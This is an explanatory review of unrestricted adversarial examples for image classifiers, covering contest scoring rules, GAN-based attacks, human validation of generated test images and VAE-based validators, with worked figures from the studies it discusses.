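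Half the prize pool would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers opened it to attack, and the other half to attackers. The organisers had not yet decided the size of the pool. Defenders could appeal if they thought an accepted image was ambiguous. Before the defender's prize was paid, a review board would re-examine every attack image the judges had rejected, so that a defence could not win because valid attacks had been wrongly rejected.

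### How far the challenge ran

The organisers began with a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks. Two add noise to labelled photographs and the third rotates and shifts them, so nobody had to judge the altered images. The leaderboard is in the project's GitHub repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. An undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two noise attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% against all three attacks. For all these scores, the classifier was allowed to abstain on one image in five.

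A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues describe a deliberately uninteresting defence that also stops both noise attacks. It adds random noise to its input and rounds its output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the class boundary that one attack tries to follow, and the rounding hides the small changes in confidence that guide the other.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the project's front page with a status note from April 2020, when the organisers were verifying Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The last change to the code dates from September 2020. The page lists no winner or payment, so apparently the contest phase never opened and nobody won the prize. The organisers did select the photographs in their dataset by unanimous agreement among judges, but they seem never to have applied that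 rule to a disputed attack image.

The vast majority of later work stayed with norm-bounded attacks, according to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini also co-wrote.

### The 2021 competition and its two scores

The 2021 competition did finish. The official contest page, Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021), lists 1,559 teams and $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for first place. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams.

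Only attackers took part. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect. The organisers had chosen photographs that those classifiers labelled correctly. Chen and colleagues wanted to encourage large, visible changes that mislead a classifier without confusing people.

In the first two stages, software scored the entries with the formula

score = 100 × S_ASR × S_FID × S_LPIPS.

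S_ASR is the reported success rate. The other two factors come from automatic image-quality measures and also run from 0 to 1. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the attack images as a group with the originals. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares each attack image with its own original, using the internal activations of a neural network. For an LPIPS distance d between 0.2 and 0.7, the factor is

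S_LPIPS = √(1 − 2(d − 0.2)).

A distance of 0.2 or less doesn't lower the score, and a distance of 0.45 lowers it by about 29%. At 0.7 or more, the score is zero no matter how many images fool the classifiers.

Chen and colleagues added LPIPS to stop contestants from cheating by submitting ready-made images from the internet, but it also penalises a generator that draws a new picture. Neither measure checks whether an image still matches its label, so a small edit that turns one species of bird into another could score very well.

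Twenty teams qualified for the final, ten on their scores and ten on the recommendation of the organisers' experts. The organisers ran the teams' programs on 5,000 unseen photographs. Five human annotators compared each misclassified image with its original and decided by majority vote whether the meaning had changed. If it had, the image scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality mark divided by five. The printed quality scale gives 1 to the best images, but the formula makes sense only if 5 was best, which is how the winners read it.

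Three teams' results show how much these marks mattered. The winners published their average mark, and the other two teams published their success rates. The formula gives the remaining figures.

| Team | Place | Images misclassified | Average mark out of 5 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 1st | 77.5% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| Advers | 4th | 95.5% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 5th | 78.4% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

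Advers fooled the classifiers far more often than the winners did but came fourth. Its images may have looked worse, or more of them may have changed their meaning. The average mark does not show which happened, because it includes a zero for every image that changed its meaning.

The human-confirmed success rates are therefore uncertain, even though annotators voted on this question. A confirmed image earns at most one point, so the winners had at least 2,210 confirmed images, or 44% of the 5,000. They had at most 77.5%, the share of their images that were misclassified. For Advers the range is 36% to 95.5%, so the fourth-place team may have produced more confirmed errors than the winners.

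### How the winners adapted to the scoring

AdvRandom's members describe their method in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022). The final score depends on the success rate multiplied by the average mark, so they looked for the smallest change to each photograph that would still fool the hidden classifiers. They used two groups of eight networks as stand-ins for those classifiers.

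Their program first built noise against one group, changing each pixel by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. It then tested the image on the other group. If that group's confidence in the correct class was below 1%, the program stopped. Otherwise, it repeated the process with a limit of 6, then 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64. The noise was therefore heavy only on photographs that were hard to attack.

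This is a norm-bounded attack with a separate budget for each image. The fourth and fifth teams also used L∞ limits, and the fourth said it had tried many kinds of attack and chosen this one for its higher machine score. The third team included LPIPS in the loss its attack minimised, while the second mainly altered the fine detail of each photograph. None of the five generated a new image, and the contest rewarded small changes even though it was meant to encourage large, visible ones.

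Later tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that the competition missed weaknesses to changes in colour and texture. They attacked an adversarially trained network that was 80.3% accurate on unaltered photographs. A version of the contest method lowered its accuracy only to 78.7%, but another of their attacks, which changes colours and textures, lowered it to 47.8%. Both figures assume that the original labels still hold, so part of the larger drop may come from images that no longer match their labels. Even so, adding noise is a poor way to look for weaknesses in a network trained to resist it.

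Research on generated images also used the contest's automatic measures. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, used FID and LPIPS to judge an attack that searches the latent space of a VAE, and reported no human check. On both measures, converted to scores out of 100, ordinary PGD noise scored above 97 on every classifier, about the same as the new attack. Yet Xiang and colleagues describe the noise as perceptible and their own images as more natural, a difference that barely shows in the scores. They also had to limit how far the latent vector could move, because larger steps were more likely to produce unrealistic images.

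### What unanimity costs and what it buys

Fazlija and colleagues say both contests asked for altered images that people would not recognise as altered. That roughly fits the 2021 contest's scoring, but the 2018 contest also let attackers submit new photographs or obviously edited ones.

| Misclassified image | 2018 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new, clear photograph of a bird | Counts | Scores little or nothing |
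| A bird recoloured bright blue, still clearly a bird | Counts | Counts, but loses marks |
| A bird half hidden by leaves | Rejected | Counts, if the original looked like that |
| An image on which one judge dissents | Rejected | Counts |

Requiring judges to be unanimous discards some images that the classifier really did get wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each judge independently hesitates over or misreads 5% of clear images. A rule that needs three judges to all be certain then rejects 14% of the clear images, while a majority vote of five rejects about 0.1%. The split votes in the study by Song and colleagues showed that judges disagree much more often than this on generated images.

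A unanimity rule may also discard a larger share of the images that matter, those that fool the classifier. *Defuse* (2021), which uses generated digits and house numbers to debug classifiers, reports slightly lower agreement among annotators on images from regions that the classifier gets wrong. The paper takes this as a sign that these images are more ambiguous, but some may only be hard to recognize, and the rule discards those too.

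Wrongly rejecting some images mattered fairly little in the 2018 contest. An attacker needed only one confirmed error, and Brown and colleagues expected that someone whose image was rejected would usually upload a similar one, so a classifier with many weaknesses would still lose. But if a tester uses the same rule to estimate how often an attack succeeds, every wrongly rejected image lowers the estimate. A defence that survived the 90 days would also have been tested only on large, complete objects, so it might still fail on a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car.

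In return, a claimed error is hard to dispute. Suppose each judge is equally likely to call an ambiguous image a bird or a bicycle. The chance that three judges all choose the class the attacker needs is one in eight, compared with one in two for a majority of five. Even one in eight is too high when an attacker may submit ten images a day, as the 2018 rules allowed, because the chance that at least one of ten such images gets through is 74%. This is a good reason to also require definite answers and allow appeals.

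The 2021 annotators also had an easier task. They saw the original beside the attack image, which can help someone recognise an otherwise unclear object. They also judged whether the meaning had changed, not whether the classifier's answer was wrong. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and faint noise changes the classifier's output from "dog" to "ball", the image counts as a successful attack because its meaning is the same, even though both answers describe something in the picture. The 2018 rule excludes photographs that contain both a bird and a bicycle before scoring.

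## Dunn and others, 2019: why more robust classifiers attract more false failures

The 2018 contest could ignore the intended label because judges were to look at every image, but an attack that trains a generator needs a label for each image at every training step, long before anyone sees the results. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, by Isaac Dunn and three colleagues, describes such an attack. Dunn's group changed the GAN itself, rather than searching a finished GAN for images that fool a classifier, as Song and colleagues had done. They tried the attack on a provably robust classifier and an ordinary one. People confirmed a smaller share of the robust classifier's apparent errors, and there are general reasons to expect that.

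### Training a generator against one classifier

The group began with a conditional GAN that already generated good digits. Its ordinary loss, like an AC-GAN's, rewards realism and the intended class. The group then fine-tuned the GAN with a second loss. For an untargeted attack, this loss is the target classifier's confidence in the intended class minus its highest confidence in any other class, the same quantity that Maryam and colleagues lower in their search. Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights but not the target classifier. Afterward, the generator makes each attack image in a single pass, which the group estimates is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the search by Song and colleagues.

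The two losses push the generator in conflicting directions. To measure this, the group scaled the gradients of the two losses to length one and projected one onto the other. The result is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two random directions, it would rarely be more than 0.001 from zero. The projection tended towards −1 when training started from random weights, but the conflict was much weaker when training started from an already trained GAN.

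Even a mild conflict would produce the −1, because when training on the sum of two losses settles, their gradients cancel out and so point in opposite directions. The measurement shows that fooling the classifier competes with drawing good digits, but not how many of the attack's images fail to match their intended labels.

The group also introduced an "attack rate" µ. At each step, the program with probability µ uses the loss for fooling the classifier, and otherwise trains on the ordinary loss alone. Without it, almost all the images soon fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic, and the group warned that their correct labels might change. For the MNIST attacks µ was 0.1, so about nine steps in ten only taught the generator to draw properly. A higher µ yields more misclassified images of lower quality, so the reported success rate depends partly on a setting the attacker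 chooses.

### What people saw in the digits

The robust target was Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier, which Song and colleagues had also attacked. The program kept only misclassified images, and the group collected 100 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers for each intended digit. The group repeated the study with an ordinary network, and again with the GAN before fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched the intended digit in the untargeted attacks.

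| Intended digit | Fine-tuned GAN, robust classifier | Fine-tuned GAN, ordinary classifier | Plain GAN, robust classifier | Plain GAN, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 96 | 75 | 76 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 | 57 | 98 |
| 2 | 75 | 81 | 60 | 68 |
| 3 | 53 | 92 | 71 | 80 |
| 4 | 76 | 85 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | 75 | 83 | 60 | 73 |
| 6 | 82 | 94 | 66 | 85 |
| 7 | 80 | 92 | 40 | 77 |
| 8 | 83 | 91 | 79 | 85 |
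| 9 | 90 | 98 | 88 | 84 |
| All | 80 | 90 | 66 | 80 |

With the fine-tuned GAN, the robust classifier had the lower confirmed share for all ten digits. In targeted attacks on this classifier, the share fell below half for three pairs of classes: 43% for 3s meant to be classified as 0s, 46% for 3s as 6s and 49% for 2s as 9s.

The digits that workers confirmed least often differ from those in Song and colleagues' study. For attacks on the same classifier, workers in that study confirmed 94% of the 3s and 57% of the 1s, compared with 53% and 87% here. So which labels fail depends heavily on the generator and the attack, as well as on the classifier.

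Each overall figure rests on about 1,000 judgements, so sampling error alone cannot explain a gap of ten points. But the two classifiers also differ in architecture. Kolter and Wong's has two convolutional and two dense layers, while the ordinary one has three layers of 256, 128 and 32 units, which one appendix calls fully connected and another convolutional. The paper does not give the ordinary network's accuracy. To save money, the group had people judge only one of the five certified classifiers it attacked, so a single odd training run could also have affected the result. Without the 3s, the gap would shrink to seven points, 83% against 90%.

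Another of the paper's appendices allows a check without human judges. The group took about 20,000 images made to fool each classifier and counted how often the other classifiers gave a label different from the intended one. Any good classifier should do this when an image clearly shows the wrong digit, so the count is a rough upper limit on the number of such images. One certified classifier assigned a different label to about half the images or more in every set, so its results aren't useful here. The rates for the remaining classifiers were 1.3% to 2.7% on images aimed at the ordinary network and 9.0% to 20.2% on images aimed at Kolter and Wong's classifier.

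These figures suggest that many of the images people failed to confirm were ambiguous or misjudged, and did not clearly show another digit. They also support the direction of the 80-versus-90 gap, but only partially, because a genuine error can also carry over from one classifier to another and raise the count.

### No human labels for ImageNet

On ImageNet, the group fine-tuned BigGAN to attack an undefended network. Within 40 steps of fine-tuning, the network misclassified more than 99% of the generated images. Targeted attacks were harder, and typically took about 100 steps before the network assigned more than 10% of the images to the chosen class.

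Image quality suffered, with the Inception Score typically falling from 70 to 12. This score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. A fall can mean that the images have become hard to recognise. After a targeted attack, it can also mean that the attack fooled the separate classifier into assigning every image to the same class. The score does not measure whether an image matches its intended label.

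The paper reports no human labels for these images, so the 99% is only a reported success rate. In the group's 2020 study, judges rejected 28% of BigGAN images even before any alteration.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) reuses the method of the 2020 study and cites that study for the claim that about 80% of the altered images keep their label. The 80% figure excludes the 28% of images that were rejected, so people would confirm the label for only about 58% of all the images.

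### The selection effect

The plain GAN is the simplest example of why a better classifier might have more false failures. Both classifiers were given images from the same generator, with no attack. People confirmed 80% of the ordinary classifier's apparent errors but only 66% of the robust classifier's.

The earlier example of 10,000 random digits can be turned into a formula. Let g be the chance that a generated image does not show its intended class (2% in that example), and e the classifier's error rate on the images that do (1%). If the classifier gives the same answer as people on the wrongly drawn images, then

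reported success rate = (1 − g)e + g

and

genuine share of the flagged errors = (1 − g)e / ((1 − g)e + g).

With g fixed at 2%, the formulas give these results.

| Classifier's error rate e | Reported success rate | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 91% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |

The generator is equally good in every row. As the classifier improves, it makes fewer errors, but the generator's mistakes remain, so those mistakes make up a larger share of the failures the tester collects.

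The formulas also help to interpret the plain-GAN results, though only roughly. The ratio of genuine to false failures is (1 − g)e/g, so for a fixed generator it is proportional to e. The ratio was about 2 for the robust classifier and 4 for the ordinary one, which implies that the ordinary one misread correctly drawn digits about twice as often. This error rate is for generated digits and may differ from the rate on real ones, and the workers' own mistakes make the estimate less accurate. Fine-tuning roughly doubled both ratios, to 4 and 9, so the attack apparently added real errors faster than it spoiled labels.

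The effect shrinks the relative differences between classifiers. In the table, one classifier has an error rate of 0.1% and another has 1%, a tenfold difference, but the attack's reported success rates against them are 2.1% and 3.0%. Improving the classifier cannot bring the reported rate below g.

If the attack also changes g, the ranking can reverse. Suppose (with invented figures) that an attack on a weak classifier finds many real errors, so e is 50% and g stays at 2%. Against a strong classifier, it finds fewer errors and distorts more digits, so e is 20% and g is 40%. The reported success rates are 51% for the weak classifier and 52% for the strong one, so the strong one looks slightly worse. Yet genuine errors make up 49% of the images for the weak classifier and 12% for the strong one.

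A classifier can also look better by repeating the generator's mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same images, with g at 2%. The first has an e of 1% and labels the wrongly drawn images as people do, so its reported rate is 3.0%. The second has an e of 1.5% but outputs the intended label for half of the wrongly drawn images. It makes more errors of both kinds, yet its reported rate is only 2.5%.

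Training on generated images with their intended labels could produce such a classifier. Dunn's group trained one on 80,000 attack images per round, presumably with those labels, and found that a newly fine-tuned GAN could still fool it after 30 rounds. The attack rate was 0.4, four times the rate in the human study, and the paper reports no human labels for the images, so the result does not show how many of the later failures were real.

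Having people check the flagged images removes the false failures, but the confirmed share is still a poor measure for ranking classifiers, because a low share can mean a strong classifier or a bad generator. With e fixed at 1%, for example, a better generator that cuts g from 2% to 0.5% raises the confirmed share from 33% to 67%.

### The same pattern without a GAN

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used a tool called DeepJanus to make a cleaner comparison. It turns a handwritten digit into a drawing made of curves, then moves the points that control the curves' shape. It looks for pairs of nearly identical digits where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong.

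They tested two MNIST classifiers that differed only in learning rate, which left one with 99.11% accuracy and the other with 84.34%. People labelled 90 misclassified images per classifier, with one person per image. The labellers did not see the original digit in 21 of the images from the more accurate classifier and 8 from the less accurate one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). They confirmed the original digit in the other 77% and 91%, close to the 80% and 90% that Dunn's group found. They were also less sure of the digits they confirmed for the more accurate classifier, with an average confidence of 0.46 against 1.52 on a scale from −2 to 2.

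The contrast was sharper for a simulated self-driving car. DeepJanus altered the shape of a road until the car left its lane, and Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid only if its bends met American highway guidelines. Of the better system's 142 failures, 1 happened on a valid road, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse one. Because Riccio and Tonella used a written rule to decide which roads were valid, hesitant judges cannot explain this result.

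The better systems in Dunn and others were more accurate but had no training to resist small changes. This fits the selection effect, which depends on how often a classifier errs, whatever the reason. Dunn and others also use the effect in their test, which a system passes if it fails only on invalid inputs.

### Why fooling a robust classifier can change the picture

Robust classifiers may also push an attack towards images that actually show another class. Many attacks follow a gradient, which gives the change in each pixel that most quickly raises the score of a chosen class. Following it on an ordinary network makes the image grainy. Earlier work had found that on a network with adversarial training, the same procedure makes the image resemble the chosen class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) call this property perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General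 Property of Robust Classifiers?*, they found it in a second kind of robust classifier, which averages its scores over many noisy copies of the image. Their evidence is a set of striking pictures, without human ratings.

The link seems to run both ways. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust. The cause is less clear, but *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the alignment to off-manifold robustness, meaning that these classifiers are less affected by changes that make an image less realistic than by changes that turn it into another realistic image.

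In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured the effect on people. They altered photographs to fool either an ordinary network or a robust (adversarially trained) one, then showed people each photograph for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. The largest changes had an L2 size of 30, ten times the budget used in the adversarial training. At that size, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal when the changes were made to fool the robust network, while changes made to fool the ordinary network had very little effect. When the robust network was used to make a photograph look like a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

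These experiments changed pixels directly, whereas fine-tuning uses the classifier's gradient to change the generator's weights. A robust classifier could therefore train the generator to draw the other class. This may be why fine-tuning lowered the confirmed share of 3s in the MNIST study from 71% to 53% while raising it for every other digit. Dunn's group did not test this explanation. If it is right, g is higher for robust classifiers, so the reported ranking can reverse.

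### Robust classifiers also make real errors

None of this justifies dismissing a robust classifier's failures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used BigGAN to find 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Their search gives the generator a mixture of two classes, such as lion and race car, and looks for an image that one classifier confidently assigns to the first class and the other to the second. The images therefore have no single intended label to trust. Ten people then chose between the two classes for each image.

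The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, but no classifier did much better than the others, as one could have. The people largely agreed with each other. The majority view of the others predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, each classifier matched them only about half the time.

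The participants could not answer "neither", so some images may show nothing they would have named unprompted. The study also had no ordinary classifiers for comparison. Still, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that the search had not targeted, and these matched people's choices only 61% to 73% of the time. Those with higher robust accuracy did not match people noticeably better.

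## Riccio and Tonella, 2022: five image generators judged by people and by software

Software engineers also test image classifiers, usually to find faults before release. They use test input generators, which make new images and report the ones a classifier appears to misclassify. Someone then has to investigate each reported failure, and that work is wasted if the classifier was right. Dunn and colleagues (2021) explain that most tools deal with this much as norm-bounded attacks do, by staying close to an image with a known label. No known rule guarantees the label for changes made inside a generative model, so the tools at most limit the size of the change and assume that the label still applies.

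In 2022 Riccio and Tonella tested this assumption on five published tools. They asked whether each image was valid, meaning a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels, and whether it still showed the class it started from. They also compared people's judgements of validity with those of two automated validators.

### Three ways to make a test image

Two of the tools change pixels. *DeepXplore* (2017) lightens or darkens the whole image, covers a small patch with random pixels, or alters random squares. *DLFuzz* (2018) adds noise and counts an error whenever the altered image gets a different label from the original. Both are also designed to raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the test images activate.

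Two of the tools use generative models. Kang, Feldt and Yoo introduced the first, Sinvad, in *SINVAD* (2020). It encodes a test image with a VAE and changes the latent vector until the classifier's output changes. Riccio and Tonella kept the VAE for digits and substituted BigGAN for ImageNet. Dunn and colleagues introduced the second, Feature Perturbations, in 2020. It alters a generator's internal activations, scaling each change to how much that activation normally varies, so that the same nominal change isn't too large for units whose values stay in a narrow range.

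The fifth tool is DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella built for their 2020 study to redraw digits as curves. They found no good way to draw complicated photographs like this, so they left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test.

### Two assessors per image

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, or 1,080 in all. To save computing time, every search started from an image of a 5 for MNIST and SVHN and an image of a pizza for ImageNet. Each collection had one ordinary classifier.

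The assessors were 220 Mechanical Turk workers, two for each image. For digits, they could choose any of the ten labels or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". For ImageNet, they had four options: pizza, the classifier's output class, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Every survey included one image with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella accepted only surveys in which the worker labelled that image correctly.

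Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both assessors said it belonged to the task and invalid if both said it didn't. If only one said it did, they dropped the image. This is looser than their own definition, because they did not ask assessors how confident they were. The rule also covers only whether an image belongs to the task. They do not explain what happened when one assessor saw a 5 and the other a 6, so some ambiguous digits may have counted as valid.

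### Validity and label preservation come apart

The paper reports label preservation as a percentage of valid images. Converting these percentages to counts also gives the share of all generated images that people confirmed.

| Collection | Tool | Valid, of those agreed on | Kept the label, of those valid | Confirmed, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 75 of 93 | 69 (92%) | 69% |
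| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 of 99 | 98 (99%) | 98% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 96 of 96 | 56 (58%) | 56% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 93 of 94 | 50 (54%) | 50% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 of 96 | 89 (93%) | 89% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 52 of 68 | 41 (79%) | 41% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 70 of 73 | 35 (50%) | 35% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 67 of 74 | 6 (9%) | 6% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 61 of 75 | 28 (46%) | 28% |
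| SVHN | DeepJanus | 46 of 76 | 4 (9%) | 4% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 18 of 20 | 17 (94%) | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 of 20 | 19 (95%) | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 6 of 10 | 5 (83%) | 25% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 of 20 | 20 (100%) | 100% |

On MNIST, people recognised a digit in almost every image from DLFuzz and the two generative tools, so validity alone doesn't distinguish them. But DLFuzz kept the 5 in 99% of its valid images, while the generative tools kept it in little more than half. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black, so fewer of its images were valid, but those that people could still read were nearly always 5s. Moving through a generator's latent space can change a digit into another one, while damaging the pixels tends to make it unreadable.

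### A hundred house numbers from Sinvad

For SVHN, 90% of Sinvad's images were valid by human judgement, but only 9% of the valid ones kept their label. Out of the 100 images the tool produced, this means:

| Judgement of the two assessors | Images |
|---|---|
| A house number, still a 5 | 6 |
| A house number, but not confirmed as a 5 | 61 |
| Not a house number | 7 |
| Disagreement, so dropped | 26 |

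The 90% figure is 67 out of 74 and excludes the 26 dropped images. Measured against all 100 images, validity is 67%. This is arguably the better figure, because an image that one of two people says is not a house number at all hardly meets a definition that requires a confident label. Even if every dropped image were a clear 5, the human-confirmed success rate would be only 32%.

The 61 images in the second row are the hardest to catch. A tester would immediately suspect a smeared or broken digit, but a clean 1 looks like an ordinary house number, and only the record that the search started from a 5 shows that something is wrong. If the classifier outputs 1, it is right, but the tool reports that it misclassified a 5 as a 1. This looks like a serious fault because the image is perfectly legible. To catch the error, the tester has to compare the digit in the image with the intended label.

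Some of the 61 may still be real errors, for instance if people saw a 1 and the classifier output 7. The digit surveys collected enough data to count such errors, but the published results don't include that comparison.

The way Sinvad searches makes it likely that the classifier was often right. One of its scoring rules, which the search tries to minimise, is

score(x) = ∞ if the classifier's output is unchanged, and |E(x) − E(x₀)| otherwise.

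Here x₀ is the starting image and E(x) is the latent vector of x. The search looks for the smallest latent change that alters the output, but the rule does not require the digit to stay the same. Kang and colleagues chose this rule to find images on the border between classes. They call the results "semantically ambiguous" and show one that could be a 4 or a 9. Such images can help a developer see where a classifier's boundaries lie.

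House numbers are also hard to read, which may have lowered all the SVHN rates. The photographs are small and sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, and the study reports no human labels for unaltered ones. Even DLFuzz kept the label in only half its valid SVHN images, perhaps because it doesn't limit the total change, so small additions of noise can build up. But people recognised the 5 in 79% of DeepXplore's valid images, so poor legibility can explain only a small part of why Sinvad's rate was as low as 9%. Sampling error can't explain it either, because with 67 images the true rate is probably between 4% and 18%.

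Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. This explanation fits the results on SVHN and ImageNet but not those on MNIST, where Feature Perturbations kept slightly fewer labels than Sinvad. Maryam and colleagues nevertheless adopted a limit of this kind in their follow-up with diffusion models.

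### Twenty pizzas

Feature Perturbations preserved the label in all 20 ImageNet images. With so few images, the true rate could be well below 100%. Even if the method changed one label in seven on average, it would preserve all 20 labels about 5% of the time.

The starting class probably matters more than the sample size. When Dunn and colleagues tried the method on random ImageNet classes in 2020, people confirmed only about 58% of the images, with the total including images they rejected even before alteration. At that rate, 20 out of 20 would be almost impossible. Dunn's group required the classifier to output a randomly chosen class, which takes larger changes than causing any error. But a pizza is also easy to recognise in almost any shape or colour, and "pizza" was one of only four answers in the survey.

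Weissl and colleagues later used ten ImageNet classes, including three kinds of shark. The three generative tools they compared kept the label in 79%, 46% and 29% of judgements. Nine or eleven people judged each image, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study kept images on which people disagreed, so its label-preservation figures reflect that uncertainty.

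In the 2022 study, dropping such images made Sinvad look much better on ImageNet than it was. The two assessors disagreed on 10 of its 20 images. They judged 6 of the other 10 valid, and 5 of those 6 (83%) kept their label. Riccio and Tonella describe this rate as comparable to the other tools' because the difference was not statistically significant, but a test on six images could hardly have detected one. Out of all 20 images for each tool, assessors confirmed 5 from Sinvad and 20 from Feature Perturbations as valid with the label kept, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

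The digit results also depend on the starting class. Confirmed rates varied widely from digit to digit in the study by Song and colleagues, so a study that used only 5s can't give a general rate for a tool. The classifiers had no special robustness training, and the selection effect suggests that a smaller share of errors would be confirmed with a stronger classifier.

### How a VAE can check an image

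Having two people look at every image is slow, so testers would like software to remove the invalid ones. Both validators in the study do this with a VAE trained on the same images as the target classifier. A VAE rebuilds images similar to its training data well and should rebuild others badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is invalid.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the first validator, SelfOracle, which warns a self-driving car when its camera shows unfamiliar conditions. Write x for an image and x′ for the VAE's reconstruction. If the image has N values (width × height × colour channels), the reconstruction error is the average squared difference,

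d(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell-like curve for positive numbers, to the errors on the training images. The tester chooses what share of normal images the validator may wrongly reject, and the curve gives the matching threshold. Riccio and Tonella set that share at 0.01%, or one image in ten thousand.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa introduced the second validator, DAIV, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021). Its decoder gives a mean and a spread for every pixel, which DAIV uses to calculate how probable the original image is under the reconstruction. Setting a threshold also requires images that clearly don't belong. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing for MNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN, then chose the threshold that best separated each pair of collections. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella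 used the celebrity faces from CelebA.

### Agreement of 78%

The validators agreed with people on 78% of images, averaged over the two programs and the three collections. The published counts imply that a program accepting every image would have scored 88% by the same averaging, because most of the images were valid.

The 95 images that both assessors called invalid are a better test. DAIV rejected 40 of them and SelfOracle 29. The house numbers that DeepJanus redrew in black and white account for 30 of DAIV's rejections and all 29 of SelfOracle's. These drawings look nothing like photographs, so the validators rejected nearly all of them, including the 46 that people could read as house numbers. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

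Both programs did badly on DeepXplore's MNIST images. SelfOracle accepted all 18 that people called invalid and rejected 60 of the 75 valid ones. Real MNIST digits have a completely black background, which DeepXplore often lightens. People ignore a grey background, but it makes the reconstruction worse. DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, apparently for the same reason. These errors cast doubt on an earlier result by Dola and colleagues, who used DAIV without a human check and concluded that 42% of the images from three test generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, were invalid.

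On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted everything, including four of Sinvad's images and two of DeepXplore's in which neither assessor saw any real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns edges, textures and patches of colour that it can combine into almost any image. It can therefore easily rebuild a patchwork of realistic fragments, even one that shows no recognisable object. DAIV's VAE could also rebuild many of the celebrity faces, so no threshold separated the faces well from ImageNet photographs.

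Dola and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles it learned from. They therefore limited their experiments to MNIST and SVHN, where earlier work had not found this problem.

### Why a changed label passes the check

Better reconstruction would not help either validator detect a changed label, because neither uses the intended label. SelfOracle accepts an image when d(x, x′) is below the threshold, and DAIV accepts it when its probability is high enough. An image that started as a 5 and became a clean 1 therefore gets the same score as it would if the generator had been meant to draw a 1. The training set is full of clean 1s, so any validator that accepts ordinary house numbers has to accept this one too.

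The SVHN results support this. Both validators accepted all 100 of Sinvad's images, but people confirmed the label of only 6. Sinvad's decoder is itself part of a VAE trained on house numbers, so it tends to produce images that the validators can rebuild.

A stricter threshold could raise the average quality of the images while lowering the share that are confirmed errors. It removes the least typical images first, and these may include an oddly written 5 that the classifier really misreads, while the clean 1 stays in the test set.

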